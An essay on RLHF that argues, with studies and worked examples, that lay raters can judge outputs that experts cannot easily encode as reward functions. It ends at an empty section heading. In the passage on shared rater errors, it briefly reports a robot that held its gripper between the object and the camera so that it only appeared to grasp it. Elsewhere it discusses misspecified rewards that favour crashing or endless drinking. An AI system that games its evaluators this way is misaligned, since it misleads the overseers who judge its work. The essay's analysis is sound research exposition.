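# Why non-expert raters can judge preferences that experts could not easily encode as a reward function

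## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs instead of a formula a programmer wrote in advance. Researchers first worked it out on video games and simulated robots, and developers now use it widely for chatbots. Usually, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Lay raters, who have no professional knowledge of the output's subject or of machine learning, have done much of this work. The case for relying on them rests on the claim that picking the better of two outputs takes less expertise than writing down what makes an output good.

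In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two chatbots in February 2025. One describes, in tidy rhymed couplets, a fish who finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other rhymes only every second line and jokes that each lap of the bowl feels new because of the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. Most readers will have a favourite within seconds, but writing a formula that picks the same favourite is much harder. A point for every rhyme would favour the couplets, but it would also favour doggerel. A point for every fresh idea would require a formula for freshness. Lambert contrasts the poems with a question like who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer.

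### Reward function, policy, reward model

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a system does, and training pushes the system towards higher totals. Arcade games already have a score that a programmer can use unchanged as the reward. In Breakout, for example, the score rises whenever the ball breaks a block. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that answering emails or running a business comes with no such score; the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

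The policy is the system under training, seen as a rule for choosing actions or words. More exactly, it maps everything that has happened so far to a set of probabilities for the next action. A chatbot that has written "A little goldfish, bright and" might give "bold" a probability of 60 per cent and "small" a probability of 5. If r(o, a) stands for the reward for taking action a after observing o, then a run of k steps earns r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ), and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that this total tends to rise. (Many versions count later rewards a little less than earlier ones.)

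A reward model is a reward function learned from people's judgements rather than written by hand. After training on thousands of choices between pairs of poems, it might score the first goldfish poem 1.4 and the second 0.9. Only the difference between the scores is used to predict which poem people would choose, so adding ten to both would not change the prediction.

In RLHF, the policy produces outputs, people compare pairs of them, software fits the reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran these steps concurrently, so new comparisons kept arriving as the policy changed. A lay rater who prefers the second of two poems need not know which line made it better, because the learning algorithm has to work out which choices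 led to a good result. Leike and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of "credit assignment" from the user to the system.

### Three meanings of "non-expert"

In writing on RLHF, "non-expert" can mean someone who lacks knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the output's subject, or training as a rater. A cardiologist who has never programmed lacks knowledge of machine learning and perhaps training as a rater. A student paid to judge a chatbot's answer about chest pain may lack all three.

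The argument is strongest for people who lack only machine learning expertise. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) wanted anyone who knew the task to be able to teach it, regardless of their knowledge of programming or AI. In their system, TAMER, a person watches a software agent act and signals approval or disapproval. They noted that some tasks, such as piloting a simulated helicopter, require an expert, while judging the flight requires much less expertise. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to order four ways of teaching a system by the expertise they require. Assigning a reward to every possible situation requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the system's own attempt, and ranking two attempts.

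Lay raters have no particular reason to know how well a system will learn, but the more useful verdict can depend on it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater comparing two routes for a vehicle, a quick one beside a cliff and a longer one that avoids the danger. The quick route is better if the trained system can follow it exactly. If the system will copy it imperfectly and drive over the edge, the rater should choose the longer one.

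The argument is weakest for raters who don't know the subject, and the early work did not really make it for them. Knox and Stone's definition of the problem includes a trainer who understands how to measure performance on the task. Similarly, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a person who can compare two robot movements without being skilled at controlling the robot, but who knows the target task. Nearly everyone knows enough to judge a walking robot or a goldfish poem, but hardly anyone knows enough to judge an answer about drug interactions. A lay rater can tell which answer is clearer and kinder but often cannot tell which is true. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced its work with DeepMind, OpenAI had already warned that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. Similarly, in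 *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's assistant on the choices of crowdworkers (people who do short tasks online for pay) but did not focus explicitly on honesty, which they thought other techniques might teach more effectively.

Training as a rater falls somewhere in between. The amount has varied, and raters with no training are probably rarer than the word "non-expert" suggests. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The contractors in the 2017 work had short written guides, and those who judged Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes. For one simulated robot, their instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. A contractor following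 those instructions is partly applying a rule that someone else was able to write. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, by 2026 professional workforces were producing the data for the most popular language models, under extensively detailed instructions that covered corner cases.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Some goals resist translation into a reward function, even by specialists. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. In medicine the difficulty can sit in a single number: as Akrour and colleagues note in *Programming by Feedback*, a reward designer has to put a value on a patient's death, and any value is fairly arbitrary. *CueLearner* (2025) adds a practical obstacle, which is that a machine in the real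 world may lack the information that a simple formula would need.

2. Judging an output takes less than stating the rule behind the judgement. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

3. Comparing is easier and more consistent than scoring. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for asking which clip was better instead of asking for a number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes the same claim along with its price: one comparison conveys relatively little information.

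4. Many comparisons suffice to fit a reward model that works on new outputs. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch, so the reward model has to grade a great deal that no person has seen. Leike and colleagues state as an open assumption that software can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Their ground for optimism is that machine learning has coped with other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog.

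5. Lay raters' verdicts track the intended goal, or miss it only at random.

Developers can therefore train a system towards a goal that nobody has written down, using the judgements of people who could not have written it down.

The argument about reward functions rests on the premise that judging an outcome can be easier than stating the rule for judging it. This is easily confused with the claim that judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and Lambert calls it a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. These claims explain how a person can train a system to do what that person cannot. But a rule can be hard to state even when judging is no easier than doing. A good cook may find it as easy to make a sauce as to judge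 one and still be unable to say what makes a sauce good. Checking a sum and stating the rule for a correct sum, however, are both easy, so the argument gives little reason to use human raters for that task.

The conclusion covers only the comparison between lay people who judge answers and specialists who write a formula. None of the five premises gives a reason to prefer lay raters to specialist raters. The cardiologist can also pick the better of two answers about chest pain, presumably with fewer mistakes. The reasons for preferring lay raters in that case would have to be that they cost less, that there are more of them, or that ordinary users are the people the system is meant to please.

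The consequences would differ depending on which premise was false. If reward designers could write the goal down, RLHF would still work but would be unnecessary. If scoring were as easy as comparing, developers could collect scores, and Knox and Stone's trainers already judged one agent's behaviour at a time. If a useful reward model took more comparisons than anyone could pay for, the project would stall, but its developers would notice.

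Random errors differ from person to person, so their effect shrinks when many judgements are pooled. If 101 raters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of picking the better answer, the majority will pick it about 98 per cent of the time. Shared errors are mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the more confident answer even when it is wrong, asking a thousand of them only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Additional raters with the same view could have made the same mistake.

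Researchers modelled rater error from the start, but mostly as random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. Akrour and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, separated a user's consistency (the preferences agree with one another) from the user's competence (the preferences agree with the goal), and conceded that the computer cannot tell the two apart. In the data, people who are consistently wrong look exactly like people who are consistently right. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), which concerns robots that learn from crowdsourced feedback, says that people may not know the best solution to a task, that their feedback may then be biased as well as noisy, and that having many non-expert supervisors makes the problem worse.

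Much of the argument is older than its best-known application. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) considered swarms of robots. The designer knows how the swarm should behave but not what reward to give each robot, and can hardly demonstrate the behaviour. Someone watching can still say which attempt went better. They called this person the expert, but explained that they meant "more a knowledgeable person".

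Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, first applied the argument at scale in 2017, using deep neural networks as both policy and reward model. They wanted a method that would handle tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, allow non-expert users to teach the system, scale to large problems, and require little user feedback. Contractors who did not know the algorithm supplied most of the human judgements on standard tasks, but the researchers judged the clips for new behaviours, including the simulated backflip that became the method's showpiece.

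## Why experts struggle to write a reward function

The backflip is a good place to start testing premise 1, that some goals resist translation into a reward function, because the researchers also wrote a reward for it by hand. OpenAI published their code in 2017, next to the version learned from comparisons. It controls Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, and ends in a single line:

`backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)`

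The documentation for Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a current version of the simulator, explains what the numbers measure. The robot has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, with a motor at each of its three hinges, and the simulator supplies eleven readings at every time step. The formula turns six of those readings, along with the motor commands, into four terms:

- `backroll` is how fast the torso is rotating backwards, in radians per second.
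- `height` is the height of the torso in metres.
- `vel_act` multiplies the force at each hinge by the speed at which that hinge is turning, then adds up the three results. It is large when the motors are driving the movement hard.
- `backslide` is how fast the torso is travelling backwards, in metres per second.

Suppose the torso is 1.5 metres up and rotating backwards at 6 radians per second, a little under one full turn per second. Let `vel_act` be 3 and `backslide` be 1. The bracket comes to 1.0 + 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.8, and the reward is 6 × 1.8 = 10.8. If the torso stops rotating, the reward drops to zero however high the robot is. Multiplying by `backroll` matters because if the terms were added instead, the robot could collect points for height just by standing there.

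The formula has no term for landing upright, and it doesn't use the torso's angle, although that is one of the eleven readings. A robot about to land on its head earns the same 10.8 as one about to land on its foot if the other readings match. After landing, a robot earns zero whether it is standing still or lying still on its back. The formula presumably worked because a robot on its back cannot easily jump again to collect more reward, so a good landing came as a side effect. The designer also has to decide when a run ends. Under Gymnasium's default settings, it ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, which would stop any backflip almost as soon as it began.

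The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. It worked, but they found the resulting backflip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

This is an anecdote about one task, and it can't prove much. The researchers judged their own work, knew which clip was which, and gave no measurements of how well either robot flipped. They had also trained one of the two robots on their own taste, which gave it an advantage when they judged elegance. Writing the reward took two hours, while an evaluator spent an hour or less on comparisons, but that hour doesn't include building the system that learned from them. If anything, the anecdote counts against a strong reading of premise 1, since a capable team wrote a reward for a backflip in about two hours.

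### Thirty experts and four numbers

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. That means writing a reward, training a system on it, watching what the system does, and changing the numbers. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report the same method for all eight self-driving papers whose authors described their process to his team.

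Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions for a gridworld, a small board on which a software agent moves one square at a time. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some routes. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

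The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, with a $10 bonus for those whose agents finished in the top ten. They came from four American research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, so the "experts" here had real training in the subject but did not necessarily design rewards for a living.

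The reward function had just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the numbers that match the goal exactly next to those one participant submitted.

| State of the agent | Reward that matches the goal | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

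The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This ranking is plausible because a thirsty agent can't eat. But the learning algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole run, and an agent that never leaves the water collects 0.3 on most of its steps.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the worst case on the smaller of the study's two boards. On a lucky trip, the agent might walk nine steps to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eat for ten steps (10 × 1.0 = 10), and walk nine steps back while hungry and thirsty (9 × −1.0 = −9), for a total of roughly 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that stayed at the water for those 28 steps would earn 8.4 if it were never thirsty, and 4.5 if it were thirsty for three of them. Most trips would go worse. With a one in ten chance of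 thirst at each step, the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food about 61 per cent of the time and has to turn back without eating. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this participant's reward is to keep drinking forever. With the numbers in the middle column, the lucky trip earns 10 and staying at the water earns nothing.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, so even an agent that maximised one of them perfectly would have fallen short of the real goal in at least some layouts of the board. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only with adjacent corners could therefore have missed the fault. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) write in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*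 that having to find one reward that works across many environments makes the job "challenging and frustrating".

The main cause was the mistake shown in the worked example. Some 83 per cent of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was in itself, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would accumulate. Booth and colleagues point out that earlier research had found the same short-sightedness in lay people who trained agents with numerical feedback, so knowing the theory evidently doesn't prevent it. Someone who watched one complete run in which the agent eats and another in which it only drinks would not need to add up rewards.

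The second fault was overfitting, which here means tuning a reward until it suits one learning algorithm and works badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on the easy boards, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Under an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's early reward scored 138,092 and their final one scored 1,031. A larger computer experiment suggests that carelessness was not the only cause. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then changed one setting, such as how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards, and ranked them again. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order.

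The study is weaker evidence for premise 1 than its headline numbers suggest, because the goal was easy to write as a reward function. The correct reward values were 0, 0, 1, 1, and every available algorithm could learn from them. Yet 97 per cent of participants added hints to speed up the learning, such as a bonus for not being thirsty, and these often changed which policy was best. The experts struggled to predict how an agent maximising their reward would behave. That should be harder with a more complicated reward, but the study tested only this one small world.

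Published reward functions contain the same kind of mistake. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 point for each step of progress and loses 1 point for a crash. Driving four steps and then crashing earns a total of 3, while staying parked earns 0, so the reward favours the crash. Knox and his co-authors checked nine reward functions from papers on self-driving cars, and seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. The designers presumably did not intend this, and they had more than an hour to write the functions.

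In all of these cases the designers could have said what they wanted. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s had a different problem. Their programs applied hundreds of if–then rules to imitate a specialist, such as a doctor identifying an infection. Programmers tried to draw these rules out of specialists in interviews. The specialists could handle the cases but often couldn't state the rules they were using, and the rules they did state could fail on unusual patients. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, called the work of extracting rules "knowledge acquisition" and considered it the bottleneck. Someone writing a reward for medical answers would face both problems. They would have to find out what makes an answer good, and then choose numbers that give good answers the highest total.

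### Lay raters against the formula

Booth and colleagues studied only reward designers, so their results can't show that lay raters would have done better. Testing that would require training systems on the same task with both a hand-written reward function and one learned from lay raters' preferences.

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 crowdworkers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics to compare clips from simulated driving, locomotion and video games. For driving, the researchers also wrote a reward function that balanced eight factors. The policy trained on this handwritten reward succeeded in 70 per cent of drives on average, and the one trained on the crowdworkers' comparisons succeeded in 71 per cent. The handwritten reward did better at cruising (71 per cent against 62) and at dealing with cars that cut in (85 against 80), while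 the comparisons did better at left turns (70 against 53). Each figure comes from only three training runs, so the overall result is best read as a tie.

Matching a carefully designed formula is a good result for people who couldn't have written one, but these lay raters had a lot of help. They received a description of the task and standards for judging it, plus five examples that the researchers had annotated and analysed. The researchers also had experts label a small set of clips, and discarded crowdworkers' labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on those clips. With these measures, the crowdworkers reached 98 per cent agreement with the experts in a trial on the left-turn task. So some of the experts' knowledge reached the system through the instructions and filtering instead of through a formula.

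On locomotion tasks, handwritten rewards averaged 81.6 with the most reliable of the three learning algorithms, against 73.3 for crowdworkers' comparisons, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. But the comparison was unfair because the researchers measured performance with the handwritten reward. A policy that walked in a way people preferred but earned less of that reward would have counted as worse.

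In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simulated spacecraft touched down on its landing pad, a measure that favours neither side. The reward for this task, Lunar Lander, is a weighted sum of eight features. Eleven practitioners, all with master's degrees or doctorates, received the features and had only to choose the weights, guided by 15 pairs of clips in which someone had marked the better landing. The table below compares their rewards with rewards from other sources.

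| Source of the reward | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Five practitioners working unaided | 20% |
| Six practitioners who also saw how well their weights agreed with the marked preferences | 63% |
| Weights learned from 148 comparisons, standard method | 50% |
| Weights learned from 148 comparisons, the researchers' new method | 70% |
| The simulator's default handwritten reward | 100% |

The practitioners changed their weights between 40 and 50 times on average, so they weren't giving up early. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had found a similar benefit from showing practitioners how well a reward matched human preferences, though there they chose between ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent.

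The comparisons therefore did better than unaided experts in a single session, but worse than a finished handwritten reward. The groups were tiny, and one of the researchers, not a lay rater, made all 148 comparisons. The study supports the claim that this goal is easier to specify by comparing than by choosing weights, but it doesn't show whether lay people compare as well as experts.

Some evidence suggests that lay people can write rewards too. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people from an online recruitment site videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and asked them to fill in a grid of scores that would produce the same behaviour. In the main study 53 per cent of the rewards were wrong, and in two follow-ups 33 per cent were. The match with the 53 per cent in the earlier study is a coincidence, and because the tasks were different,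 it does not show that lay people and experts do equally well. Participants did no better when they could list the facts that should be true at the end, although they found that quicker and much preferred it. Each task involved only six or seven facts and a few actions, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Still, both groups make many mistakes on small tasks, which makes it harder to assume that writing a reward is a skill that specialists have and lay people lack.

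### Goals that are easy to write

Many goals are easy to write down, which is an objection to premise 1. A video game has a score, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Knox gives two examples of common, correct rewards. An agent that receives 1 for winning a board game and 0 otherwise will maximise its chance of winning, and an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a destination will take the quickest route. In each of these cases, the machine can record the outcome people care about and use that record as the reward.

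A reward function can fail if it departs even slightly from recording outcomes. Suppose the designer instead gives 1 point for every step towards the destination and 0 for every other step. The agent can then earn points forever by stepping back and forth without arriving, even though this reward looks more helpful. Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes and leave out how to achieve them, which nearly all of Booth and colleagues' participants failed to do.

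Human judgement may only add noise when software already measures the outcome well. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons from non-experts for each of five Atari games. On Breakout, the policy trained on these comparisons scored 33.5, while a policy trained on the game's own score reached 79.9, although the comparisons did slightly better on Pong and Q*bert. Raters can also be limited by what they can see. In *ICPL* (2024), volunteers watched videos of a robot hand turning an object towards a target orientation and found it hard to judge how far off the object was. Software can calculate that angle exactly from the two orientations.

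A reward function is hard to write when the available measurements cover only part of what people want. A simulator can register that a car arrived, but not so easily whether it drove considerately. Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs for certain inputs, but not that another programmer will be able to read it. Designers can keep the formula for the part it measures well and use human comparisons for the rest. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for navigation. Adding a reward learned from human comparisons to a handwritten one gave shorter paths on average and a higher success rate than the handwritten reward alone. But the raters had preferred paths that were shorter, smoother and further from obstacles, all of which a designer could measure. At least in part, the comparisons let the designer avoid deciding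 how much each of these qualities should count.

Writing quality is even harder to capture with anything a machine can record. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) trained language models to write a sentence using a given set of concepts. One model's reward was METEOR, a formula that scores a text by its overlap with reference texts. Another model's reward combined METEOR with a reward model trained on people's preferences. People preferred the second model's sentences in 682 comparisons and the first model's in 587. The second model therefore had a modest advantage, with about 54 per cent of the choices, on a task where METEOR already captured much of what the instructions asked for.

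The difficulty of writing a reward function may matter less as language models take over the drafting. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate reward functions for a racing game. Software discards those that fit badly with the preferences collected so far and trains a driver on each of the rest. A second model compares the drivers in pairs, using video, and a person gives feedback on the best driver. Nobody has to write a reward function by hand in this system, but picking the best driver still depends on comparisons.

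## Why judging an output takes less than stating the rule

Someone watching a video can often pick the better of two racing drivers without being able to drive that well or say exactly what makes driving good. Premise 2, that judging an output is easier than stating the rule behind the judgement, concerns only the viewer's inability to explain good driving. Producing a good output, recognising one and stating what makes it good are separate abilities, and any of them can be easy when another is hard.

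| Task | Producing a good one | Recognising a good one | Stating what makes it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Adjectives in a natural order | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| A funny joke | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| The product of two very large prime numbers | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Software without security holes | Hard | Hard | Fairly easy |

Native English speakers say "a big red bus" and notice at once that "a red big bus" is wrong, but few of them could state the rule they follow. With products of large primes, however, recognising the output is the hard part. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors.

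The slogan "evaluation is easier than generation" means that recognising a good output is easier than producing one, as with the Sudoku. Premise 2 is instead that recognising a good output is easier than stating the rule for it, as with the adjectives. The joke is an example of both.

### One pair against every possible output

A reward function has to correctly score every output the policy might find during training, while a rater only compares one pair of outputs at a time. Suppose a designer wants a chatbot to send customers helpful replies and writes a reward function that gives 3 points for each correct fact, subtracts 0.02 points for each word, and adds 1 point for each friendly phrase.

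| Reply | Correct facts | Words | Friendly phrases | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 100 | 1 | 12 − 2 + 1 = 11 |
| Fuller | 5 | 200 | 1 | 15 − 4 + 1 = 12 |
| Gushing | 4 | 200 | 21 | 12 − 4 + 21 = 29 |

These weights commit the designer to exact trade-offs, in which one fact offsets the length penalty for 150 words and one friendly phrase offsets the penalty for 50. The trade-offs may be sensible for the short and fuller replies, which are the kind the designer had in mind. But the gushing reply, which only adds twenty friendly phrases of five words each to the short one, easily scores highest. If the designer caps the friendly phrases, the policy may learn to add true but irrelevant facts, which score even higher. A six-word fact about the weather earns 3 − 0.12 = 2.88 points, while a five-word friendly phrase earns only 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

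A rater comparing the short reply with the gushing one can choose the short one without deciding how much one quality is worth relative to another. Comparing the short reply with the fuller one does involve a trade-off, but the rater only has to pick a reply. Picking the fuller one implies that the extra fact was worth more than 100 extra words, but the rater doesn't have to say whether it was worth 101 or 1,000. Many other trade-offs never come up, because one reply is better in every way or because the policy never produces a pair that involves them.

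The designer's job grows quickly with the number of features. The simulated lunar lander had eight, so the practitioners who set its weights had to decide how much seven of them were worth relative to the eighth. If the value of one feature depends on the level of another, there are also 28 pairs to consider, and a plain weighted sum can't represent any of those dependencies. It also can't represent diminishing returns within a single feature, such as the twentieth friendly phrase being worth much less than the first.

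This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the rater. A single verdict doesn't train anything, and the reward model fitted to thousands of verdicts also has to be right about whatever outputs the policy finds. RLHF therefore relies on the learning algorithm, rather than the designer, to generalise, as premise 4 discusses. The designer also doesn't have to foresee every fault, and can fix the formula after seeing the gushing replies. But each fix requires expressing "this is too much" in numbers without causing a new fault elsewhere, whereas a rater who is still comparing outputs during training only has to pick the other reply.

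### Judgements that people can't explain

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge "tacit knowledge". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but usually can't say how they recognise it. Polanyi noted that the police could get at some of this knowledge by having a witness pick matching noses and mouths from a large collection of pictures, although the witness still couldn't explain how the matching works. Comparison in RLHF resembles the police method because the rater chooses among options supplied by someone else and doesn't have to describe anything.

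Polanyi also pointed out that learning the rule for balancing a bicycle doesn't teach anyone to ride. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the radius of the curve has to be proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula.

These examples are not measurements. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collected experiments on whether people can say what influenced their judgements. In one of their own, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone, when asked directly, denied that it had influenced them. A study of four different nightgowns with 378 people also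 found a preference for the one on the right.

People also credited things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the passage, 86 per cent said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, but students who read the scene without it reported the same impact. When the second group saw the passage afterwards, they predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group had wrongly reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions using general theories about what ought to matter, and that their explanations are right only when those theories are right.

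If so, a reward designer who interviews people about their preferences will mostly collect their theories about those preferences. A formula built on the qualities that shoppers named would not have reproduced their choices of stockings. But the choices were no better than the explanations, since no pair was better than the others. The experiment supports the claim that people struggle to state the basis of a judgement, but it gives no reason to trust the judgement. The shoppers also shared a bias towards the right-hand pair, though a developer can cancel this particular bias by randomising which side each output appears on.

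Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics have objected that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that people did have access to theirs. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence of unconscious influence depends on how well awareness was measured, but they still think that how people judge is likely to differ from how they say they judged.

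Premise 2 can be true however most of this dispute is resolved. People may know their own reasons, as long as those reasons fall short of a rule that would reproduce their choices.

### Jam, posters and university courses

A better test would measure both the quality of the judgement and the effect of explaining it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. According to a teaching video by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the jams ranged from the experts' favourite to one they had placed at or near the bottom. One group of students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other wrote down why they had chosen their main subject at university. The experimenter threw away what they had written, and the students then rated each jam from 1 to 9.

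The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the students' rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 for students who wrote about their studies and 0.11 for those who gave reasons, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. With five jams and no ties, a student who swapped both the experts' first and third places and their fourth and fifth would score 0.5, while one who swapped only the second and last would score 0.1.

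Students with no training in tasting came fairly close to the experts' judgements until they were asked to explain their own. Putting the judgement into words seems to have changed it. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the likely mechanism with a Monet. A viewer may like the painting as a whole but, when asked why, find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. The viewer then adopts the lower opinion that these reasons imply.

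Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since a student who prefers a different brand hasn't made a mistake. They therefore ran an experiment that measured how satisfied people were later with their own choices. Forty-three students, all women, rated five posters and took one home. Two posters were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous. Twenty-two of the students also gave reasons for their preferences. Of these, 14 took one of the paintings, compared with 20 of the 21 who gave no reasons. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, even though both groups had rated their chosen posters about equally highly on the day.

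Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose among university courses and compared their choices with the ratings of students who had already taken the courses. One group gave reasons, and another had to evaluate every piece of information about every course. Both groups followed the ratings less closely than students who only read the information. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Thinking Too Much*, the effect was weaker for those who gave reasons, and on one measure they did not differ significantly from the comparison group. Evaluating everything made students discriminate less between the courses, presumably because they gave minor details nearly as much weight as important ones.

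All of these samples except the one for courses are small. In the jam study, most students also tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have been explaining tastes they had partly forgotten. The MIT Press Reader points to a footnote in the original paper about an early version in which students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam. Those students agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of them.

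Later work on giving reasons has produced mixed results. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made judgements worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, found no significant difference when people gave reasons before rating their options. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify some of their judgements became less confident in them but no less accurate. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's video shows a gap about as large as the original one, but it was made to teach the method, so it adds little as a replication. Giving reasons probably makes judgements worse on some tasks but not on many others.

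Premise 2 requires even less than that. It holds if explaining a judgement leaves it intact but the explanation still can't be turned into a formula. It also doesn't depend on the popular theory that people decide better when they stop thinking. In an early experiment on that theory, 60 per cent of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25 per cent after deliberate thought. According to the MIT Press Reader, a later experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage. RLHF raters can think about a pair of outputs for as long as the task allows.

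A larger gap in the evidence is that the jam study compares lay people's judgements with their own explanations, while the argument for RLHF compares those judgements with rules written by specialists. Specialists may be much better at explaining. Professional tasters have a vocabulary for jam that students lack, and Wilson and colleagues report that analysing their reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot. The case against specialists' rules therefore has to rest on the difficulties that reward designers and builders of expert systems have had. The jam study does suggest that lay raters' choices are more useful than their explanations, though this may not be true of experts.

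### When an unexplained judgement is any good

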